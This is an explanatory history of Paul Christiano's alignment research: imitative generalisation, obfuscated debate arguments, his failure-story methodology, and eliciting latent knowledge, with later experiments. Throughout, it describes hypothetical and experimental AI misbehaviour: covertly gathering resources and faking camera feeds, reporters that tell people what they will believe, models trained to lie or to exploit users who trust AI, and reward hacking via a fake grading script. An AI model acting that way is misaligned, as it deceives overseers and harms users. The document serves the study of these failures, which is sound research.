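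An invented example shows how the two terms trade off. Z1 is a plausible text with a prior of 0.1, and a person who believes it gives each outcome that occurred a probability of 0.6. Z2 looks far-fetched and has a prior of only 0.001, but leads the person to give each outcome a probability of 0.8. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Data points | Score of Z1 | Score of Z2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -2.3 | -6.9 |
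| 10 | -7.4 | -9.1 |
| 20 | -12.5 | -11.4 |

The higher score wins, so Z1 leads after ten data points and Z2 after twenty. Z2 starts out a hundred times less plausible but gains a factor of 4/3 on Z1 with every data point, which puts it ahead from the seventeenth onwards. Only the ratio between the two priors affects the result, which helps because people find it easier to compare two texts than to give either an absolute probability.

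In *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), Spencer Becker-Kahn points out that this objective picks out the single Z a person would find most probable after updating on all of D. Christiano wanted a Z that could itself express uncertainty, for instance by giving a range for how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Becker-Kahn could not see how to get more than a single best estimate from any of the concrete descriptions of the method.

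### Huskies on snow

Many readers found the original post hard to follow. In January 2021, Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, wrote a simpler version, *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, which gave the method its now better-known name. Her example is a set of dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. A network trained on them may learn that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. It will then misclassify new photographs of huskies on grass.

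In Barnes's version, Z is a set of written instructions for labelling the pictures. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with a white lower half" fit the training photographs equally well, so the second term of the objective does not favour either. The prior favours the first, because people know that a breed's name refers to the animal and not to the ground. Labellers given the right instructions can then recognise a husky on grass even if they had never heard of the breed.

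This is also how the method is meant to address inaccessible information. The trainers score Z by how well it helps people predict outcomes that are already known, and people then use the same Z to answer questions they cannot check, so nobody rewards a model for giving believable answers to those questions. An AI that only attached an explanation to each forecast would offer less protection, because the explanation might have nothing to do with how the AI reached the forecast.

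Christiano saw two main obstacles. The first was that searching for a good Z while also training f might be much harder than training one network on D, which would make the method uncompetitive. To make the search easier, he suggested having people propose texts or small changes to them, training a model to imitate their proposals, and searching among that model's outputs. The second was that a person with a few pages of notes would not even match someone who had spent years practising on D, let alone a network trained on all of it.

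### A Z too large to read

To get past human level, Christiano allowed Z to grow into something like a library. Amplification or debate would then produce the two judgements that a person had made alone. For example, two models might debate what to predict about x if everything in the library were true, quoting short passages from it. The human judge would need to understand very little of the library beyond the quoted passages.

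A Z of trillions of words is too long to write down or to improve by editing, so Christiano proposed representing it with a second model, Mz. In the simplest version, a user gives Mz the number i and it returns the i-th word of Z. He doubted that a flat text would work and preferred a tree, in which Mz explains a complex object in terms of slightly simpler ones, then explains those in turn, one step at a time, until it reaches something a person can read.

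The search would also work with Z indirectly, by adjusting z, a compact list of numbers that determines which library Mz represents. It would maximise the same objective, with z in place of Z. The developers would therefore end up with numbers that a person can't interpret, and would depend on Mz to turn them into readable text.

Christiano was excited by the result. A month after "Inaccessible information", he wrote that he no longer had a candidate obstruction that would defeat amplification and debate. He added that the new post was far from a convincing argument that the method was feasible, and that any of several machine learning problems might still make it fail.

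### Translating Klingon

Two months later, Christiano gave a concrete case in *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020). He soon changed the title to call it an intent alignment problem, after a reader took the original to mean that bad translation was itself dangerous. In his example, developers train a language model on large amounts of English and Klingon, an invented alien language. None of the texts are translations of each other, and nobody speaks both languages. The model becomes fluent in both, so in some sense it knows what Klingon sentences mean. The developers want it to explain the Klingon in English as well as it can, including where it is unsure.

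Human feedback does not help much, because a person who knows no Klingon cannot tell which of two explanations is better. Debate is also difficult. If two models disagree about whether "qapla" means "great success" or "minor success", they would have to settle it by combining weak evidence from many sentences, and the reading of each sentence depends on what its other words mean. The models may not even have retained the evidence, just as a fluent speaker of Spanish cannot list the conversations from which they learned a word.

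Christiano's "vague hope" was to train a helper model alongside the language model. The helper explains Klingon phrases to a person, who tries to predict the next word of a Klingon text. These explanations serve as Z. The developers adjust the helper to improve the person's predictions. Later the person uses the same helper to judge proposed translations, and the developers train the translator on those judgements.

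A reader pointed out that the helper could lead the person to predict correctly without teaching them anything true about the text. If a Klingon text lists fruit and the next word is "pineapple", the helper could tell the person the next word, or invent a story about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Christiano had already written that the scheme depends on having the right prior over helpers, since otherwise the helper could be another copy of the language model. He thought a crude prior, that a helper should mostly explain what terms mean, might be good enough for translation, but he had no credible way to represent a prior over complex programs in general.

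### Failures too rare to show up

Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, questioned the step in which a network imitates people on a random sample. He argued that even if the network cannot tell training from use, it could give catastrophic answers at random, rarely enough that none appear during training. Hubinger, who had calculated such risks a year earlier, agreed.

Christiano accepted that random sampling guarantees only good average behaviour, so developers would still need something like adversarial training for rare failures. But he argued that without the new method, trainers could not use adversarial training properly, because they would not know enough to tell good behaviour from bad. The method was meant to reduce the problem to robustness, which it did not solve. When another reader asked whether adversarial examples, which are slightly altered pictures, would still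 fool an image classifier trained this way, he said yes.

Rohin Shah raised a related doubt in the Alignment Newsletter, and Becker-Kahn quotes it with approval. The method gives an AI an incentive to generalise as people do, but the AI might still want power and imitate people only to get it. A commenter on Christiano's post asked how developers could safely learn a new prior with networks that still have the old one. An agent hidden in the original system would have strong reason to corrupt the replacement and make it look harmless.

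### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A large Z also depends on debate or amplification working well, and both began to look weaker in late 2020. Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported in *Debate update* on debates between people about physics problems, with judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but knew little physics. Dishonest debaters could often build a long argument for a false answer in which almost every step was sound and neither side knew where the mistake was. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

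Their formal recipe starts with a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but neither debater knows which. The debater defends each claim in the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false, then eight, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks 100 at random has about a 10% chance of finding the false one.

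The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct argument, and the judge has no reliable way to tell the two cases apart. Earlier proofs that debate could settle very hard questions assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, people may be able to trust only arguments that are small relative to the computation used in training, or that would be wrong only if they contained many mistakes.

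Barnes hoped that imitative generalisation would fill part of this gap. Debate suits conclusions that people can reach step by step, but much of what a model knows comes from patterns in data, which Z is supposed to capture. If Z is so large that people need debate to read it, imitative generalisation has the same weakness as debate. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a new debate protocol called prover-estimator debate. It lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as a dishonest one, provided that small errors in the probabilities of the individual steps do not overturn the conclusion.

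### Christiano's retreat from very large libraries

In January 2021 a reader asked Christiano what Z adds if people already have amplification, since they could use it to consult D directly. He answered that they would still have to work out what to do with D, at least as well as ordinary machine learning does and without introducing new alignment problems. A trained network's weights are a compressed version of D. To compete with the network, Z therefore has to hold about as much information as the weights, and he expected it to be roughly the same size.

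That was also his main reservation. A competitive Z might have to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network", and finding one that people could reason with might be the original problem in another form. He had moved away from a Z far larger than the network and compressed into Mz, partly because of obfuscated arguments. He now wanted to solve an easier case first, in which people have plenty of time to study a Z the size of the network. Even in this case, as he discussed in "My research methodology", the best Z may describe the world at so low a level that people cannot find in it the things they care about.

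Barnes had suggested that such a Z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 detects dogs' ears". This could be far shorter than a text. A blind person labelling photographs from written instructions would have to calculate edges and shapes pixel by pixel, whereas with an annotated network they could read off which detectors were active. The danger is that a note could be false. Calling the snow detector a husky detector, for instance, would work perfectly on the training photographs. The prior has to give such a note a low probability, for example because a person notices that the supposed husky detector responds to snow and ignores ears, tail and coat.

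Barnes compared imitative generalisation with Microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, study what it has learned and use that knowledge without running the network as an agent. Imitative generalisation would search directly for a readable object instead of extracting one from a trained network. Both proposals fail if no readable object contains everything the network knows.

### How plausible is a whole library?

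"Learning the smooth prior" (April 2022), by Geoffrey Irving with Shah and Hubinger, studies another weak point. Answering one question may take only a few passages of Z, but Prior(Z) is a judgement about all of Z. Becker-Kahn works through this difficulty for a Z that consists of many separate statements, where the prior is the probability that they are all true.

If 1,000 statements each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004% if they are independent and 99% if they must be either all true or all false. For a real library, the chance is somewhere in between, depending on how its statements bear on one another. People can work out these relationships for only a few statements at a time.

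Irving considered assuming that each statement depends on only a few others, but found that this fails because generative models can often move gradually from one sentence to another. A model could start from a description of a husky, change it slightly thousands of times and end with the statement that ripe tomatoes are usually red. Each sentence is closely related to its many neighbours, but the first and last are unrelated, and there is no natural cutoff between them.

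He then speculated that people might work out the probability of the whole from the probabilities of all small groups of statements. Becker-Kahn used a four-sided die to show that this cannot be literally true. In one such case, the three claims are that a roll is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 1 or 4. Any two are both true with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If the last claim is instead that the roll is 2 or 3, every pair still has probability 1/4, but all three can never be true together. A dishonest debater could exploit such a case by presenting the pairs as evidence about the whole. Irving and Shah thought the next step was to understand when the assumption fails and how large a safety margin it would need.

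Irving expected Z to end up as something like the network's weights. Becker-Kahn concluded that imitative generalisation might then become a version of Microscope AI, and asked whether to give up on imitative generalisation, but left the question open. Irving replied that interpretability would face the same difficulty. If some of the information to be conveyed from a model is statistical, people will need a simplifying assumption to understand it, whichever tool they use. He saw two ways to achieve safety. Either the simplified probabilities are close enough to the model's, or something like ELK works and developers can restrict the model to acting on knowledge people can interpret.

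### The nearest experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested the full method, in which people supply both the prior and the predictions. Becker-Kahn quotes Barnes as saying on the podcast AXRP in April 2021 that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, only impractical versions that pointed in the right direction.

The closest recent work is *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, a project by Caleb Biddulph and colleagues that began in summer 2025. They compared two ways of teaching a language model to earn a reward. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, while GEPA leaves them unchanged and has a second language model repeatedly rewrite the first model's instructions. What the model learns through GEPA is therefore written down as text, much as it would be in Z.

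The researchers deliberately used flawed rewards. One rewarded the model for endorsing users' delusions, but only if those users tended to trust AI without checking. GEPA produced explicit instructions to look up how the user had treated past advice, then debunk or confirm the delusion accordingly. Models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned in their written reasoning that they were treating the two kinds of user differently. When the researchers deleted the instructions to exploit a reward, the models generally exploited it less and did better at what the researchers wanted.

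These results bear on Christiano's worry that a readable text would be harder to find than good weights. In two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Providing GEPA with examples from a model already trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. This approach resembles Barnes's suggestion of starting the search from a trained network.

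The experiment had no counterpart to the human prior, and a few of its texts show why one would matter. One instruction described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". The instruction didn't mention cheating, but it made the model more likely to copy a wrong answer from a fake grading script in the question.

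## "My research methodology" and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

"Inaccessible information" and "Learning the prior" came out of a method that Christiano later described in *My research methodology* (March 2021). He would propose a way to train an aligned AI, look for a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong, and then repair or replace the proposal. He had recently left OpenAI, and in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session that spring, he said this was largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work.

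Christiano wanted to rule out what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its makers and resists their attempts to correct it. A failure story is a plausible account of how a training algorithm could produce such misalignment. One failure story was enough for him to reject an algorithm, even if the events in it were unlikely. He also rejected any algorithm that was not competitive.

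### Why one failure story is enough

Most ways of avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano wanted an algorithm that would work however those facts turned out. He admitted this might be impossible, but thought such a high standard could make the research easier. Thinking of one failure story takes less time than working out how an algorithm behaves in practice. Researchers can also use simple or extreme toy cases, since the algorithm has to work in those too, and they don't need to predict what future AI will look like.

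A commenter doubted that this would save time, because ruling out every story seems to require understanding the algorithm's behaviour. Christiano replied that researchers were far from an algorithm that was hard to break, so they could go through proposals quickly for a while.

Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that appears to work, meaning that nobody can tell a plausible story about how it would fail. His optimism came largely from what he called "a soup of optimistic intuitions". Ten years earlier he would have given a much lower figure, and he had found that people surprisingly often either solve a theoretical problem or learn why they can't. Even so, he listed feasibility among his biggest concerns about the method.

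If a vague algorithm survives, Christiano fills in details, which makes it easier to attack. If a precise algorithm survives, the next step is to build and test it. If every algorithm fails and he has no new ideas, he looks for contradictions in the failure stories. He may then add an assumption about the world that rules out some of these stories, as he did with the strategy-stealing assumption.

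The last resort is to combine the stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible. Christiano counted this as a second kind of victory. It would identify simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable, and might show which assumptions any working method would need.

### From human feedback to a world of atoms

Christiano illustrated the methodology with his own earlier proposals, starting with plain human feedback. An AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after any series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan that should get the best rating. In the failure story, the AI has a better model of the world than the raters do, and it finds a plan to covertly gather resources and use them to show the cameras a fictional scene more attractive than any real future. Christiano thought this pretty likely eventually but far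 from certain. He rejected plain human feedback because the story was consistent with everything he knew about the world.

Amplification, which gives the raters AI assistants, fails for the reason given in "Inaccessible information". The AI's model of physics can predict events off-screen, such as what code a computer is running, but the search that found this model is too large to divide among assistants. Developers who refuse to use the model will fall behind, and those who use it can't tell whether a plan involves hacking the cameras.

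Christiano hoped that the readable Z of imitative generalization would solve this. He then imagined a case in which the best Z describes the world in terms of atoms and predicts what people do by simulating their particles. The training videos are also part of this world, as bits in a computer, so a simple procedure can read them off the simulation. Z can then predict every video without describing people or cameras.

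To find out whether someone has hacked a camera, people would need a further passage, H, explaining which arrangements of atoms are cameras and hackers. H doesn't improve the predictions, so it changes only the first term of the search's score, the log prior:

log Prior(Z and H) = log Prior(Z) + log P(H|Z)

Since log P(H|Z) is never above zero, adding H can't raise the score. If people are 90% sure that H is right, adding it lowers the score by about 0.1 (using natural logarithms). The search therefore favors the version without the explanation, even if people badly need it.

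Christiano then checked whether the story made sense and found a contradiction, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself. He felt "a temporary sigh of relief", but soon found a version without the flaw. The AI must model some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts could still be lower-level than human ones, or alien to humans. People would then face the same difficulty. He concluded that something like this could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

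### Are the stories too strange?

Neural networks will not learn to simulate every atom, and Christiano agreed that real ones would be much messier than such a story suggests. But he expected powerful networks to include steps similar to logical deduction or modelling physics. He knew of no alignment method that worked because a model was complicated, and doubted that a method that failed on simple reasoning would succeed on complex reasoning. A larger model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but they are less likely to understand all of it.

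Christiano conceded to people who favored experiments that practical work would probably outweigh theory by orders of magnitude. Only experiments can show, for instance, whether an aligned system costs 1% more to train or many times more. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, so he wanted both kinds of work to proceed in parallel. Theory was faster until there was a proposal that looked good on paper.

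The vagueness of "plausible" is harder to defend. When computer scientists study the worst case, they can point to an exact example, such as a particular graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. Nobody can specify a story about the whole world that precisely, and Christiano accepted that traditional theorists have a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case. He compared alignment with early cryptography, where researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at formal definitions. Wei Dai said this comparison had made him more pessimistic and asked why it hadn't done the same for Christiano. Christiano wasn't sure, but in his experience theorists could usually describe an attack on a practical system in advance, and the problem was that people gave security too low a priority.

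Rohin Shah supported the method but did not think he could apply it himself. One can always object that nobody fully controls what a model learns or how it will behave in new situations. Christiano replied that a story has to end with something bad happening, and that he keeps adding details about how the model thinks and why it does harm until the story breaks down or convinces him. He treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. Both agreed that this takes judgement.

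Shah also pointed out that people had raised the problem of translating an unknown language years earlier, and asked why Christiano had only now started working on a different algorithm. Christiano answered that he had probably always been able to tell some failure story about amplification, but until mid-2017 he still thought something like it might work without too many big changes.

Two other readers objected to the post's opening, which had described egregious misalignment as "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". One said that such misalignment was the default result of optimising for almost anything, and that newcomers would underestimate the danger. Christiano changed the wording and explained that he had meant something like a computer that starts sending its owner's keystrokes to a stranger after opening a malicious file. He said that this may be the default without countermeasures,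 but that good engineering should be able to prevent it.

Ben Pace, who selected the post for readers of the forum LessWrong, called it his favourite of Christiano's posts in a later review, and a better introduction to Christiano's work than the ELK report. He liked being able to see which steps were technical and which were judgement calls. He questioned one of those judgement calls, the move to AI assistants, because it may assume that people can already build aligned assistants.

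The ELK report presents the method as a game between a builder, who proposes algorithms, and a breaker, who looks for cases where they fail. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), the alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that the two are better seen as partners mapping the possible plans. He warns against treating the breaker's stories as predictions. When a breaker says that an AI might seize control of its own reward signal, the breaker means only that training by reward can't rule this out. A plan that relied on the AI seizing control would be about as bad as one that relied on it not doing so.

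Demski adds that the game works with probabilities. If a builder's plan needs at least one of ten coins to land heads, the breaker can object that all ten will land tails about once in a thousand tries, which may be too often. With billions of coins, all tails is too unlikely for that objection to matter.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, worried that each speculative danger would push researchers towards stranger and more complicated proposals. He argued that an AI rewarded for approaching diamonds might come to value diamonds before it understood its training in any detail, and that experiments could help show whether this happens. Demski replied that a builder may run such an experiment as a move in the game, but he doubted that results from present systems would apply to far more capable ones. Turner then said he was criticising the method as he remembered people practising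 it, not the idealised version.

### The guarded diamond

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It opens with a version of Christiano's camera example. An AI controls the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose result looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect.

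The predictor must in some sense have information about the tampering, since it correctly predicts what the camera will show. The researchers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, in the hope that its answers will stay truthful in harder cases.

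To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the humans each use a Bayes net, a network of variables connected by probabilities. A human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead record what is at every point in space. One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among those points and translates its location into human terms. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

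Both give the same answers in training, because people understand every case there. If a labeller makes a mistake, the human simulator scores better, since it reproduces the mistake. Once the AI can fool people, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe whenever a person would think so.

The direct translator closely resembles M*, the honest policy in "Inaccessible information". The human simulator is narrower than BAD, but the two are the same when the best-scoring answer is the one a person would believe.

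The report also returns to amplification, debate and imitative generalization. Christiano and colleagues assumed that AI assistants work as intended, and still found that ordinary training may make discoveries more efficiently than humans doing science with AI help. Imitative generalization might close that gap, but the best Bayes net could discard familiar variables such as "diamond". This generalises the story about atoms. They thought progress was still possible, since people could study the new net directly and might eventually recognise how it corresponds to the world they know. They wanted a procedure for recognising this correspondence in any net, but did not have one.

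"Eliciting latent knowledge" cites "My research methodology" in a footnote as describing essentially the same method. It traces the problem to Christiano's worry that training might produce a capable agent with goals of its own. He considered using imitative generalization to learn what the agent knows without creating it, and the gap between the AI's concepts and people's "emerged as the most obvious core difficulty". The paper also gives significant credit to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had been interested in the gap long before. The link from M* and BAD to the two reporters is an inference from their similar definitions. Pace likewise stated only as a belief that the ELK proposals were the next step after imitative generalization.

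### A round of the game

In "Inaccessible information", Christiano suggested that honesty might take less computation than working out what to say. The ELK report develops this into a proposal that penalises a reporter for relying on results from late in the predictor's calculations. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out what happens to the diamond, while the human simulator needs the finished video.

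Suppose the predictor works through events in order. A robber tampers with the camera at step 10 and takes the diamond at step 50, and at step 100 the fake picture rips, revealing the theft. The direct translator, which answers honestly, can report the theft at step 50. The human simulator must continue to step 100 to determine whether a person would notice. The trainers penalize each reporter for all the predictor's computation up to the point where the reporter answers, so the direct translator's penalty is half as large. They also penalize the reporter's own computation, because it could otherwise read only the earliest inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

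The breaker changes the robber to one who tampers with the camera at step 10 so well that nobody could ever detect it, and who will steal the diamond only if the theft can go unnoticed. An honest reporter still has to wait until step 50 to find out whether he takes it. But the tampering at step 10 already guarantees that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter can therefore save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be safe or people will think it is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty may favour a reporter that hides the kind of theft the trainers wanted to discover.

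Other rounds ended similarly. Penalising a reporter's complexity fails if the predictor's net is so large that a translator for it takes longer to describe than a simulation of a person. Checking a reporter's answers against one another may only teach it to lie consistently, though the authors thought this objection far from conclusive. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

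The Alignment Research Center then invited the public to submit proposals. It received 197 and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, according to its *ELK prize results*. Most of the submissions explored approaches that its researchers had already considered.

### Experiments and the Center's later theory

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, studied the problem experimentally. The group notes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that people usually investigate what a model knows by asking it in some way. In December 2023 Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues instead read the activations of models they had trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They measured how well a simple probe's scores separated true statements from false ones. The best probe recovered 89% of the accuracy lost when "Bob" was present, and 75% on questions harder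 than those it was trained on.

These models had learned to give the right answers when Bob was absent, so the truth was probably easy to find inside them. The ELK report is about the worst case, in which the translation from the model's concepts to human ones may be very complicated.

In November 2025, Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested ways of making models more honest on a varied set of models that lied. Simple methods did best. Combining training on general examples of honesty with prompts that asked for it raised the share of honest answers from about a quarter to about two-thirds. The researchers could measure this because they knew what the models were lying about.

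The Center itself pursued the approach that the report described as most exciting, which was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's picture of the world is, while the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that people will find coherent. If researchers could state such reasons precisely, they could also notice when the camera shows a diamond for a different reason than it did in training, and treat that as a warning.

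This requires a theory of what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu began to formalise arguments weaker than proofs, which people can revise when they notice something new. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* introduces his later work on this as a new proof system that might solve alignment by explaining what models do. Christiano left the Center in 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government, and his colleagues continued the research.

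By November 2025 they had adopted a more measurable goal, which was to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computation. The Center's work on estimating the probability of rare outputs is part of this effort. In January 2026 the Center released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, to test methods of explanation. Its researchers could fully explain only some of the smallest networks.
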